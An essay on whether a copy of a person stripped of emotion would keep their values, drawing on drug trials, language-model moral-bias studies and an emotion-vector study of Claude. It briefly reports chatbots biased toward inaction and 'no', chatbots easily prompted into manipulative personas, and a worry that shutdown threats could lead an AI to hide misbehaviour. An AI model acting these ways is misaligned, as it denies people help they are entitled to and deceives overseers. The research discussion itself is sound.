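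Even if Chalmers is right that a Vulcan has values, a Vulcan copy of a person would lack some of that person's values. The nurse may look after patients because she thinks it important, and visit her grandchildren because she loves their company. Her copy could keep the first aim unchanged, but it would have to replace the second with a judgment that grandmothers ought to visit, and her grandchildren might notice the difference. Chalmers says that he would not choose to become a Vulcan, so a copy of him without feeling would fail the endorsement test from the start.

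Most of the argument about Vulcans is about how others should treat them. Chalmers thinks killing one would be about as bad as killing a human. Smithies thinks Vulcans could matter only through their importance to beings who can feel, as a rainforest does. Luke Roelofs takes a middle position, that a being matters if it has conscious states that motivate it, whether or not these are feelings. If Chalmers or Roelofs is right, a conscious copy of the nurse would not be a mere tool just because her capacity to suffer had been removed from it.

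### Answering only when asked

The professor would have done well in most examinations. According to Scientific American, such patients pass tests of intelligence and memory as long as the examiner keeps urging them on. The examiner's questions supply the drive that the patient lacks, so more thorough questioning makes him look healthier. The professor's family saw the problem because they were with him when nobody was questioning him.

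Software that runs only when it receives a message is always responding to a prompt, like a patient answering an examiner's questions. The nurse's copy could give excellent answers about what a good nurse would do when a patient misses his medicine, but those answers wouldn't show its operators whether it would do any of it without being asked. Even the question "Would you ring his brother?" suggests what to do. A better test would give the copy a telephone, let it learn from a routine record that the patient had missed two doses, and ask it nothing. The testers would then count how often it rang somebody and compare that with how often the nurse used to.

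This test is fair only if the copy has a real chance to act. If its software stops between messages, the copy will be silent whatever it values. The testers should also watch whether it continues after the first step, because the patient with strokes in his thalamus could begin an activity when someone encouraged him but stopped as soon as the encouragement did.

Operators could make up for a missing drive with regular timed prompts asking the copy whether anything needs doing, much as Mr. M's family told him to come to dinner. This would work for scheduled needs such as meals and medicines, but less well for a patient who turns pale between two checks. The wording matters too. "What now?" would be a better test than "Shouldn't you ring his brother?", which already contains the judgment being tested.

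## Drugs that dampen emotion

KD wasn't tested before his strokes, so nobody could tell how closely the drugs had restored his old self. Experiments on healthy volunteers avoid this problem. In a crossover trial, the same people take a drug on one day and a placebo (a dummy pill) on another, without knowing which is which. Other trials give the drug to one group and the placebo to another, which measures the average effect but not the change in any one person. A single dose soon wears off, so these experiments are the closest anyone has come to reducing a person's affect and then restoring it.

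### Serotonin and sacrificial dilemmas

Citalopram is an antidepressant, one of the SSRIs (selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors). It makes neurons reabsorb the neuromodulator serotonin more slowly, so the serotonin acts for longer. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), the psychologist Molly Crockett and her colleagues gave single doses to healthy volunteers. According to NEJM Clinician, 24 volunteers took part in a crossover trial that compared citalopram with a placebo and with atomoxetine, a drug that acts on noradrenaline instead.

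People who took citalopram were less likely to approve of harming one person to save several, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid, as in the footbridge case. They also refused fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Refusing an offer costs the other player money, so Crockett's team concluded that the drug had made people more averse to harming others.

Patients with vmPFC damage do the opposite on both tasks. Their results had seemed to need two explanations, blunted compassion in the dilemmas and uncontrolled anger in the game. The citalopram results suggest a simpler explanation, that the patients are less averse to harming people in both the dilemmas and the game.

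*How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) reports that nearly all of the drug's effect on the dilemmas came from volunteers who scored high on empathy. This finding is tentative because there were only 24 people to divide into two groups. If it holds, adjusting the emotions of two copies in the same way could change the verdicts of only one.

Alternatively, citalopram may have produced the main result simply by making the volunteers more reluctant to act. Siegel and Crockett note that most such studies ask whether it is permissible to do something harmful, and that serotonin helps people hold back when they sense something bad. In the CNI model, this reluctance would mean a higher preference for inaction (I), not more sensitivity to moral norms (N).

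Two critics, Harris and Chan, worried that such a drug could make people worse. They asked whether Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger who overpowered a terrorist, would have done so if he had been more averse to harming others. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the experiment concerned innocent victims and dilemmas with no agreed answer, whereas nearly everyone thinks Schuringa was right. The other passengers were afraid; they didn't disapprove of stopping the terrorist.

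### Real money and real shocks

Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, used choices that had consequences instead of stories. They gave 89 healthy people either 30 mg of citalopram or a placebo, and another 86 either 150 mg of levodopa or a placebo. Each person then made 172 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The money was always for the chooser, but the shocks were for the chooser on some trials and for an anonymous stranger on others. The researchers had adjusted the shocks to be mildly painful for each recipient.

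At the end, a computer picked one of the 172 choices and the researchers carried it out. The volunteers knew this in advance, so they had reason to take every choice seriously. They also knew nobody would find out their choices, so they had little reason to try to appear kind. Phan's dementia patients, by contrast, knew their choices would not lead to shocks.

| Average cost the person assigned to one shock | Placebo | Citalopram |
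|---|---|---|
| Shock to oneself | 35p | 60p |
| Shock to the stranger | 44p | 73p |

Someone with the average placebo values would therefore accept an extra shock for 50p, while someone with the average citalopram values would refuse. Over the whole experiment, people on citalopram chose about 30 fewer shocks for themselves and 35 fewer for the stranger. The test statistics imply that aversion to harm rose by about 0.6 standard deviations for shocks to oneself and 0.5 for shocks to others.

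Crockett and colleagues had people press a key to add shocks on some trials and to remove them on others, and found that reluctance to press the key did not explain the drug's effect. Citalopram also did not change how much the shocks hurt. People who took it felt slightly more troubled and feeble, but these differences could have been due to chance, and the drug's effect remained after adjusting for them.

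Levodopa, the first of the drugs that revived KD, had a weaker and different effect. People on the placebo would give up about 10p more per shock to spare a stranger than to spare themselves. On levodopa this difference was no longer statistically significant, and people gave the stranger about ten more shocks in total. The evidence is weak, since the change in the difference only just reached significance and a direct comparison with citalopram did not. Still, engineers who increased a copy's drive would need to check whether they had also made it less considerate.

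### From one dose to several weeks

Many patients say that SSRIs numb their emotions, yet a single dose made volunteers mind pain more. The brain's adaptation to the drug may partly explain the difference. *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* (Langley, Armand and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which serotonin levels fell during the first week of treatment and rose over the next two. The effects of a single dose are therefore a poor guide to those of a month's treatment.

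Langley and colleagues gave 32 healthy people 20 mg a day of escitalopram, the active half of citalopram, and 34 others a placebo, for an average of 26 days. The volunteers then took a long series of tests. The drug did not affect memory, attention or self-control, but it lowered reinforcement sensitivity, which is how strongly past wins and losses guide the next choice. In a simplified version of the model, this sensitivity replaces 1/T in the earlier softmax rule. If two people have both learned that one option is better by 1, a person with a sensitivity of 3 chooses it 95% of the time, while a person with a sensitivity of 2 chooses it 88% of the time because they make less use of the values they learned.

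Low sensitivity could mean that people cared less about the outcomes or chose more randomly, and the formula can't separate the two. The effect appeared in two different tasks, so chance is a less likely explanation. In one of them, though, the effect was visible only through the model, and the volunteers' raw error counts did not differ significantly.

*Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* (2025) reports that the drug also reduced learning from punishment. The trial has the same dose, length and design, and probably the same volunteers, so it is not independent confirmation. Together, the findings resemble a mild form of the last failure in the earlier table. A copy of the nurse with this change might keep her old judgments but respond too little when a decision turned out badly.

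Moral judgment did not change significantly after the weeks on escitalopram, and neither did behaviour in the ultimatum game. The moral effects of a single dose may wear off, or the trial may have been too small to detect them. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones, such as the effects of citalopram on the shock task. The trial also used a different moral test, with neither Crockett's dilemmas nor her shocks.

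Experiments with a week or two of treatment suggest that some social effects can last beyond the first dose. Siegel and Crockett describe one in which people behaved less selfishly in a cooperation game after two weeks of citalopram. In *Preliminary evidence that sub-chronic citalopram triggers the re-evaluation of value*, Bilderbeck, Wakeley and colleagues gave 21 people in romantic relationships the drug for eight days and 23 others a placebo. They report early signs that it changed how people valued intimate partnerships, which could matter more to their families than how they judge trolley problems.

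### Patients who feel less

Emotional blunting is a loss of intensity in both pleasant and unpleasant emotions. De las Cuevas (2026), in *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment*, reviews surveys of patients on antidepressants in which the share reporting it was nearly half, about 60% (of 1,829 people) and 71% (of 953). People who feel numb may be more likely to answer such surveys, which would inflate the figures. The figures also depend heavily on how blunting is measured. *Prevalence of emotional blunting and its association with childhood adverse experiences* (2026) found published rates from 25% to 91%, even among studies that used the same questionnaire.

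Depression itself can dull emotion, and patients disagree about the cause. In a survey described in *Emotional Blunting in Hong Kong Patients with Major Depressive Disorder* (2026), about 56% blamed their depression and 45% thought their medicine was harming their emotions. De las Cuevas gives some reasons to suspect the drugs. Blunting often appears after patients start treatment or raise the dose, it may ease when the dose comes down, and it occurs in patients whose depression has otherwise lifted. In Langley's healthy volunteers, though, the only significant change on the questionnaires was in sexual function.

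Reports from patients on antidepressants are unusually useful for the endorsement test because these patients notice the change in themselves and can describe it, whereas people with frontotemporal dementia often can't tell that they have changed. Some patients say they feel less like themselves, while others are glad to be free of overwhelming distress. The same person may welcome the blunting during a crisis and resent it a year later. So whether a copy approves of its own dulled emotions could depend on how badly the original person was suffering at the time of copying.

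Patients who like the numbness may still reject decisions they made while numb. A better test would ask them, after they had stopped the drug and their emotions had returned, which of those decisions they still accepted. Patients with brain damage can rarely be tested this way, because their loss of emotion is usually permanent.

Blunting may extend to how people react to others' pain. Rütgen, Pletti and colleagues (2019), in *Antidepressant treatment, not depression, leads to reductions in behavioral and neural responses*, tested depressed patients before treatment and three months into it. According to *Downsides to the empathic brain?*, the patients reacted to others' pain much as healthy people did before treatment. Afterward, they found it less unpleasant to watch, and brain regions linked to empathy responded less. The 2019 paper's title attributes the change to the drugs, but the patients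 who reported less unpleasantness had also recovered more, so recovery could be part of the cause.

### Painkillers and other people's pain

Paracetamol (acetaminophen in America) provides a simpler test because healthy people can be given a single dose. *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* describes a double-blind experiment in which students took 1,000 mg or a placebo and heard short blasts of loud noise. Those on paracetamol found the noise less unpleasant and thought it would be less unpleasant for another student. They also reported less distress and less concern for others who had to hear it.

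In *A Social Analgesic?*, Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019) found that the same dose of paracetamol also made people share less in others' positive feelings. If that is right, the drug affects more than sensitivity to pain.

In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* (2021), Hartmann, Riva and colleagues ran a related experiment with a sham painkiller, which can reduce pain because people expect it to. If people understood another's pain by simulating it in their own bodies, the placebo should have reduced empathy specifically for pain in the corresponding body part. The experiment did not find this reduction. This doesn't contradict the paracetamol result, since paracetamol may act in other ways, but it weakens the idea that dulling one's own pain automatically dulls sympathy for the same pain in others.

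These experiments measured feelings about noise and pictures, not moral judgments or how much people helped others. *Catalyst for change* (2025), a systematic review, includes a trial in which the psychedelic drug psilocybin increased people's emotional empathy but did not change their moral decisions. Paracetamol might likewise reduce someone's sympathy without changing what they think is right.

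Concern for oneself and concern for others may share mechanisms. Paracetamol lowered both, and citalopram raised people's aversion to shocks to themselves and to others by similar amounts. If the company removed the copy's capacity for pain out of kindness, the copy might also become less troubled by its patients' pain.

### Two calming drugs with opposite effects

Propranolol blocks some of the effects of noradrenaline, slowing the heart and reducing the bodily arousal that comes with emotion. In *Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement* (Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues, 2013), 40 people took either 40 mg of propranolol or a placebo and rated 20 of the dilemmas that Koenigs had used. The propranolol group found hands-on harm less acceptable than the placebo group did, by 0.72 standard deviations, though the researchers had expected calmer people to approve of more harm. The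 groups' ratings of indirect harm did not differ significantly.

Terbeck and colleagues suggest that propranolol increases aversion to harming people, since it also reduces aggression. The drug slowed the volunteers' hearts but did not change their reported mood, so people don't seem to need a racing heart to condemn the push. This fits the finding that patients with little bodily feedback do well on the Iowa Gambling Task. However, the result only just reached significance, after the researchers dropped three outlying scores from the placebo group, and each group had only about 20 people.

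People on propranolol also gave fewer answers near the middle of the scale (29% against 41%). They may have felt more certain without having stronger values. *Noradrenergic and Dopaminergic modulation of meta-cognition and meta-control* (2025) found that propranolol affected how well people's confidence matched their accuracy in a perceptual task, but not the accuracy itself.

Lorazepam, a sedative that relieves anxiety, seems to make people more accepting of harm. Martinez, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm*, gave 41 people 0.5 mg in a crossover trial. Approval of hands-on harm rose from 34% on the placebo to 40% on the drug. An earlier experiment by Perkins and colleagues found that larger doses had larger effects, and that people became more willing to harm others for selfish reasons as well as to save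 lives.

| Single dose | What it mainly does | Approval of hands-on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Citalopram | prolongs the action of serotonin | fell |
| Propranolol, 40 mg | reduces bodily arousal | fell |
| Lorazepam, 0.5 mg | reduces anxiety | rose |

In a second experiment with 31 people, Martinez and colleagues asked whether the harm was permissible for "you" and for other people. Lorazepam raised approval from 40% to 48% for "you" but barely changed it for others (51% to 52%). This suggests that anxiety limits what people permit themselves more than what they permit others. A copy without anxiety might then give sound advice about other people's conduct but excuse its own.

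The two experiments agree less than they first appear to. In the first, approval rose only for hands-on harms, while approval of indirect harms fell by 16 percentage points, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. In the second, indirect harms accounted for about two-thirds of the rise in approval for "you". There were only five such stories per session, so a few changed answers could move the average a lot.

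In a larger trial, Martinez, Wei and colleagues (2025, *Acute lorazepam administration does not significantly affect moral attitudes or judgments*) gave the same dose to 81 people. Overall, the drug did not significantly change how much participants praised or blamed people for helping and hurting others, how sensitive they were to injustice, or how quickly they paired immoral acts with unpleasant words. This fits the second experiment, since the participants were mostly judging other people.

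In the 2025 trial, lorazepam also reportedly had larger effects on people who scored high on the placebo day. That pattern would appear even if the drug did nothing, because people who score unusually high partly by luck tend to score lower on any other day. The word-pairing test is also known to give rather different results when people repeat it.

### A bad smell in the room

A feeling can be about the matter being judged or about something else. A nurse's pity for a man who is dying alone is about the decision she has to make, but her disgust at the smell of drains on the ward isn't, and most people would prefer that it not affect her judgment. A copy of her that lost only the unrelated feelings might follow her considered values more closely than she did.

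The gain would probably be small. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* notes that Landy and Goodwin's meta-analysis found a slight effect of unrelated disgust, but that it was not significantly different from zero after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. It also cites later work that questions whether the effect can be replicated. Disgusting tastes and smells may be an exception. *Body Odor Disgust Sensitivity Predicts Moral Harshness Toward Moral Violations of Purity* cites meta-analytic support for their effect.

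Disgust may not be what makes moral judgments harsher, since discomfort alone had that effect in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox, 2016). Participants judged offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water, and those with a hand in ice water were the harshest.

Some experiments find the opposite effect. Ong, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment modulation by disgust is bi-directionally moderated by individual sensitivity*, flashed disgusted faces too briefly for people to notice, and approval of sacrificial harm rose on average. They argue that the direction depends on how easily a person feels disgust. *Modulation of incentivized dishonesty by disgust facial expressions* reports the same pattern for cheating over real money. Differences in sensitivity could reconcile the conflicting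 results, but an effect that can go either way is easy to find by chance, so other laboratories need to test it.

The wording of a moral question may affect people's answers more than the morality of the act does. Siegel and Crockett describe an experiment by Pastötter and colleagues in which a negative mood made people less likely to approve of harming one person to save many. The mood also made people less likely to approve when the researchers asked whether it was permissible *not* to harm the one, so it made them readier to say no to either question.

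Emotion about the case being judged seems to matter more than general mood. Citalopram and propranolol changed people's judgments about hands-on harm without reliably changing their mood, which suggests that the drugs altered their reaction to the case.

### How far a dose moves one person

Citalopram raised the average amount people would pay to avoid a shock to themselves by about 70%, but this was a change in aversion to harm of only about 0.6 standard deviations, because healthy people differ greatly in how much they mind a shock. If we picked one person from each group at random, the person on citalopram would be more averse to shocks to themselves only about two times in three.

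So a copy could differ a lot from its original and still look normal. Suppose the nurse would accept a shock for 35p and her copy demanded 60p. Comparing the copy with the general population wouldn't reveal a fault, since plenty of healthy people demand more. Only a record of the nurse's own choices would show the change. The crossover trials collect such records but mostly report averages.

Even the clearest of these drug effects are modest, and they don't all go in the same direction. Reducing anxiety and reducing bodily arousal seem to have opposite effects on judgment, so knowing only that a copy has "less emotion" isn't enough to predict its verdicts. We also can't extend the results to a mind that feels nothing. Everyone in these experiments could still feel pleased, frightened or sorry, and those remaining feelings may have kept their judgments close to normal.

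## Language models trained on human judgments

Unlike the volunteers in the drug trials, who kept most of their feelings, a language model may never have had any. Engineers train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing, and sometimes to predict people's choices as well. Because emotion influenced that writing and those choices, the model can reproduce emotion's effects on human judgment whether or not it has any emotion itself.

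### What deleting the emotional words leaves behind

Suppose the nurse kept notes on elderly patients who were frightened of moving into a care home. She usually pitied them, and pity made her more likely to advise against the move. Her overall rate of advising against it was

P(against) = P(pity) × P(against, given pity) + P(no pity) × P(against, given no pity)

Suppose she felt pity in 80% of these cases, and advised against the move 90% of the time when she did and 40% when she didn't. Overall, she advised against it in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% of cases, so a model trained on her decisions will learn to advise against about 80% of such moves.

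Suppose the company deletes every remark like "I felt so sorry for him" before training. The decisions stay the same, so the model still learns to advise against 80% of the moves. Without pity the nurse would have advised against only 40%, but once the remarks are gone, nobody can tell which decisions she made without it. Discarding every entire note that mentions pity would help only a little. If she mentioned it half the times she felt it, she would still have advised against 73% of the moves in the remaining notes.

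Filtering emotional wording out of the training data can also remove facts the model needs. "He is terrified of leaving his garden" is emotional, but it is also a fact about the patient that the nurse thought important. A model that never saw such sentences couldn't tell him from a man who was happy to go. Filtering the model's answers is even less effective, since it changes the wording and not the advice. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* makes the related argument that developers can reduce social bias by balancing a dataset, but that cognitive biases are harder to correct because they pervade language.

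The footbridge case may be an example of this inheritance. Greene attributes people's reluctance to push the man to an emotional reaction. *A moral Turing test* reports that two versions of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, distinguished between hands-on and indirect harm as people usually do. For *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked two later OpenAI models for advice 1,000 times on each case. GPT-4o recommended diverting the trolley in 41.5% of its answers and never recommended pushing the man.

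GPT-4o didn't need to feel alarm to answer this way, and its answers may not reflect the effects of human alarm either. It could have learned an unspoken rule of the kind May describes, or OpenAI could have trained it to be cautious about violence. The other model, o1-mini, recommended diverting the trolley 99.2% of the time and pushing the man 40.1% of the time, so the verdicts probably depend a good deal on how a company trains its model as well as on what people have written.

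### Centaur

Centaur is the best-known attempt to imitate human choice in general. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on text transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices.

Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur assigns a probability to each possible response, and a better model assigns a higher probability to the response the person actually gave. Their scores imply a typical probability (a geometric average) of about 64% for Centaur, 56% for unmodified Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in experiments outside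 its training data, including one with a new cover story and one on logical reasoning.

Much of the criticism concerns what these predictions show, because predicting a person's next choice from their earlier ones is easier than behaving like a person. If people repeat their last choice 80% of the time, a model that always predicts a repeat will be right 80% of the time, but it would make the same choice for ever if it had only its own choices to go on. Binz and colleagues had Centaur generate its own choices in three tasks, and its results resembled people's. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) also used three tasks, but found that the behaviour Centaur generated differed systematically from human data.

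Other critics doubt that Centaur thinks like a person. Science (2025) reports complaints that it can recall more digits and respond faster than people can. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) question whether it understands its instructions, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects to treating prediction as explanation.

Two papers from 2026 are more favourable to using Centaur as a stand-in for human participants. *Toward an automated science of the mind* says that people's behaviour is often hard to distinguish from data generated by models like Centaur. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, AI agents developed theories from fifty experiments on simulated participants, and researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people. The paper reports that such theories can carry over to humans.

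A bigger problem for anyone copying the nurse is that Centaur's training data leave out moral choice. They mostly concern learning and decision-making, such as working out which of several slot machines pays best. Moral choice appears only in a test after training, based on the Moral Machine, a survey that asks whom a driverless car should spare. Centaur predicted those choices well, but Binz and colleagues report no test that varied people's emotions. Emotion probably still shaped some of the choices in the training data. Many people turn down favourable bets because they hate losing, and Centaur could learn to predict this even though it has nothing at stake.

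The data also lack information about individuals, such as age and personality. Centaur can partly make up for this by using a person's earlier choices in the same experiment, but a few hundred choices between slot machines would be little help in working out how the nurse treated frightened patients.

### Ratings that ignore a changed word

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur on moral judgment. They changed the meaning of 30 short scenarios by altering a few words, or even one letter. Each of 374 people rated either the original or the reworded set from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

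People's average rating of someone cutting off an elder's beard rose from −2.94 to +0.48 when the scenario's wording changed from "to shame him" to "to shave him". The rating from a small version of GPT-4 barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. The model also rated a campaign to free *rightfully* convicted prisoners as favorably as one to free wrongfully convicted ones.

Centaur's ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's on the original scenarios (0.99) but much less on the reworded ones (0.61). That is only slightly above the 0.56 it would have reached by ignoring the new wording and repeating its old ratings. Its extra training on human choices made little difference, since Llama without it reached 0.64.

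Some of the reworded scenarios are bizarre, including one about closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well respond to such changes in wording. But the experiment shows that a correlation of 0.99 with people's ratings can guarantee little about how a model reaches its own. Cutting off the man's beard was wrong because it humiliated him, and a model could match people's rating without using that fact.

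### Chatbots that prefer to do nothing

Companies usually train chatbots further by rewarding answers that people rate as good, which can also change the chatbots' moral verdicts. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing over harm from acting. They gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems about cooperation to 285 Americans and four models, as Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

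404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates a job that helps a lot of people. In questions like this, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were, so a researcher who asked only questions of that kind would overestimate how altruistic the models are.

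The models also tended to answer "no" regardless of the question. This bias ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points in the four models, compared with 4.6 in people. The nurse's daughter might ask a copy with this bias whether her father should move into a care home, then whether he should stay in his own house, and get "no" both times. She would have to ask the question both ways to notice the bias, because asking the same version fifteen times wouldn't reveal it.

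Cheung and colleagues' last experiment suggests that the models didn't learn omission bias from human writing, even though people show it too. The chatbot version of Llama showed both biases strongly, but the version without chatbot training did not, and neither did Centaur. Human feelings could still have contributed if the people rating chatbot answers were uneasy about advice to do something drastic. Either way, a company that built the nurse's copy from an ordinary chatbot might make it more reluctant to act than the nurse herself, which would appear in the CNI model as too high a preference for inaction (I).

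### An emotion added to an unchanged act

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) tested whether mentioning an emotion changes a model's verdict. Saim and Jiang took 4,678 morally divisive everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. GPT-5.1 made two more versions of each by choosing emotions from a list of six positive and six negative ones and adding them to the text. For example, a parent who had cut a teenage daughter off from the internet did so "feeling relief" in one version and "feeling sadness" in the other. Seven models then rated the original and both new versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

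A second set contained 1,008 claims about what someone deserves, in groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, a woman may reasonably expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary or her birthday, but not because his brother has died or because she has cheated on him. Saim and Jiang added the same emotion to all four claims. They counted a reversal when this changed which pair scored higher on average.

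| | Shift with positive emotion | Shift with negative emotion | Groups reversed (positive, negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18%, 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11%, 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14%, 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3%, 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7%, 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4%, 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3%, 4% |
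| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 | not tested |

The shifts occurred on the Reddit conflicts, and the reversals occurred on the claims about what people deserve. The largest effects all came from the two smallest models, and the most capable models changed little.

Some emotions had the opposite effect from what their valence would suggest. Remorse tended to make an act more acceptable, and relief could make it less acceptable. All four human raters also judged acts more leniently when the person felt remorse. This is reasonable, because someone who regrets an act has at least noticed that something was wrong with it.

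Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the models' systematic shifts, but they had only four people rate 100 conflicts, which is too few to establish that. With a negative emotion, one person's average fell by 0.26 points and another's rose by 0.85. The average shifts for GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash were no larger than the human ones, so the claim that models overreact to emotion applies mainly to the smaller models.

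The instructions may have inflated the effects, because they told the models to consider how much the added emotion changed the act's acceptability. Saim and Jiang also didn't try adding a neutral phrase, such as "On Tuesday". Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers could depend on whether the options were called "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". Such sensitivity to trivial changes could explain some of the reversals, but it wouldn't explain why positive emotions raised Qwen-3-8B's ratings and negative ones lowered them.

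It is also debatable whether the act stayed the same. Some versions began "Out of compassion" or "Out of anger", which gives the person a motive, and most people think motives matter. Citalopram changed the people who were choosing, whereas Saim and Jiang changed what the models read about the emotions of the person acting. Their results therefore concern how models use information about feelings, and we can't infer from them how a feeling would affect a model that had one.

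### The same verdicts for different reasons

A copy could match the nurse's average verdict while ignoring everything she cared about. Suppose half her patients dread moving into a care home. She advises against the move for 80% of those who dread it and 20% of those who don't, so she advises against half the moves overall. A copy that looked only at the fees could also advise against half. To catch this, testers would have to change only whether a patient dreads the move and check whether the copy's advice changed as much as the nurse's.

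Averaging over people also hides differences between them. In Saim and Jiang's experiment, negative emotion raised ratings by about a quarter of a point on average, but it lowered one of the four raters' ratings and raised another's by much more. A model that copied the average response would mispredict both raters.

Even a copy that responded correctly to dread might be responding only to the word. The nurse would notice the fear in a father who jokes about the home but has stopped eating. Her copy would miss it if it had learned only that "frightened" and "terrified" go with advice to stay. Testers could check this with cases that show an emotion without naming it. Even if the copy passed, they would have to examine the model's internal activity to learn whether anything in it functioned like the nurse's pity.

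### Is AI without feeling like a psychopath?

Some researchers think that a machine that understands feelings without sharing them is dangerous even if its answers sound kind. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Damasio, argue this in *Preventing antisocial robots*. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from Damasio's university, fills in some of the steps:

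1. People with psychopathy can work out what others feel and produce a suitable response, but this doesn't stop them from harming others.
2. Work on artificial empathy has concentrated on the same two abilities and neglected affect.
3. A machine built this way lacks the restraint that sympathy gives most people, and developers can't write a rule for every situation it will meet.
4. So a safe machine needs to be vulnerable, and to treat harm to others as if it were happening to itself.

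In 2019, Damasio and the neuroscientist Kingson Man proposed a way to make a machine vulnerable. Certain internal variables would represent its health, and the machine would act to keep them in balance. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it.

The first step is weaker than it looks because the evidence on psychopathy doesn't settle how much empathy people with the condition lack. The comparison also leaves out their motives. They may hurt others for money, status or excitement, and their weak sympathy doesn't stop them. A language model doesn't necessarily want those things. It also learns from people who did feel sympathy, so a model trained on the nurse's notes would advise against 80% of the moves that frightened her patients, even though it had never pitied anyone.

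Developers can also train considerate behaviour directly, without settling whether the model feels anything. The chatbots that Cheung and colleagues tested were at least as altruistic as people on the cooperation problems. But they were reliably altruistic only when altruism required no action, and their training seems to have added unwanted biases. Good behaviour may also be easy to override. Crable describes work by Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student in psychology, who needed only a little prompting to make chatbots adopt psychopathic, narcissistic or manipulative personas. Prompts to be extremely kind made them roughly neutral. This is worrying, though a chatbot that can adopt a harmful persona on request isn't necessarily dangerous.

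Another reply is that human empathy is a poor standard because it favours some people over others. People tire of empathising and avoid doing it for strangers. *In praise of empathic AI* (2024) reports that ChatGPT's expressions of empathy had neither fault. But expressing empathy takes little effort, and the finding doesn't show that ChatGPT would go to any trouble for a stranger. Impartial concern might also make the nurse's copy a better adviser to the public while making it less like her, if she would have put her own husband first.

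Making a machine vulnerable could backfire. Crable notes that threatening an AI with shutdown might encourage it to hide its misbehaviour, and a machine with its own health to protect might have a similar incentive. Damasio's proposal also depends on the machine connecting harm to other people with harm to itself. The paracetamol experiments suggest that human brains make a connection like this, but Lockwood's patients show that it can fail. A machine that could be harmed but didn't care about harm to others would resemble a psychopath more than the original language model did.

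## Changing emotion representations inside Claude

Researchers can test whether anything in a language model works as the nurse's pity did by finding the internal activity that goes with an emotion concept and changing it. The best-known study to do this examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is the nearest thing in AI to the research on brain damage. It also let researchers compare the same model with and without the change, a comparison neurologists can rarely make with a patient.

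### How to find an emotion vector

As a language model reads or writes, each word sets off a pattern of activity that researchers can record as a long list of numbers. An emotion vector is a direction in this activity that corresponds to an emotion concept. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found vectors for 171 emotion words, including "happy", "calm" and "desperate", as follows:

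1. Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, about 205,000 stories in all.
2. The researchers fed the stories back to Claude and recorded its internal activity, mostly using a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. They skipped the opening of each story, where the emotion might not be clear yet.
3. They averaged the activity over all the stories about one emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. For fear, this leaves whatever distinguishes frightened characters from characters with other feelings.
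4. They removed patterns that also occur in emotionally neutral text.

The researchers checked the vectors by running Claude on a large collection of other documents. Each vector responded most strongly to passages about the matching emotion. In a stricter check, a user told Claude how much Tylenol (paracetamol) they had taken for back pain. Only the number changed between versions, so a vector that merely detected frightening words would not have reacted differently. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector grew more active and the "calm" vector grew less active.

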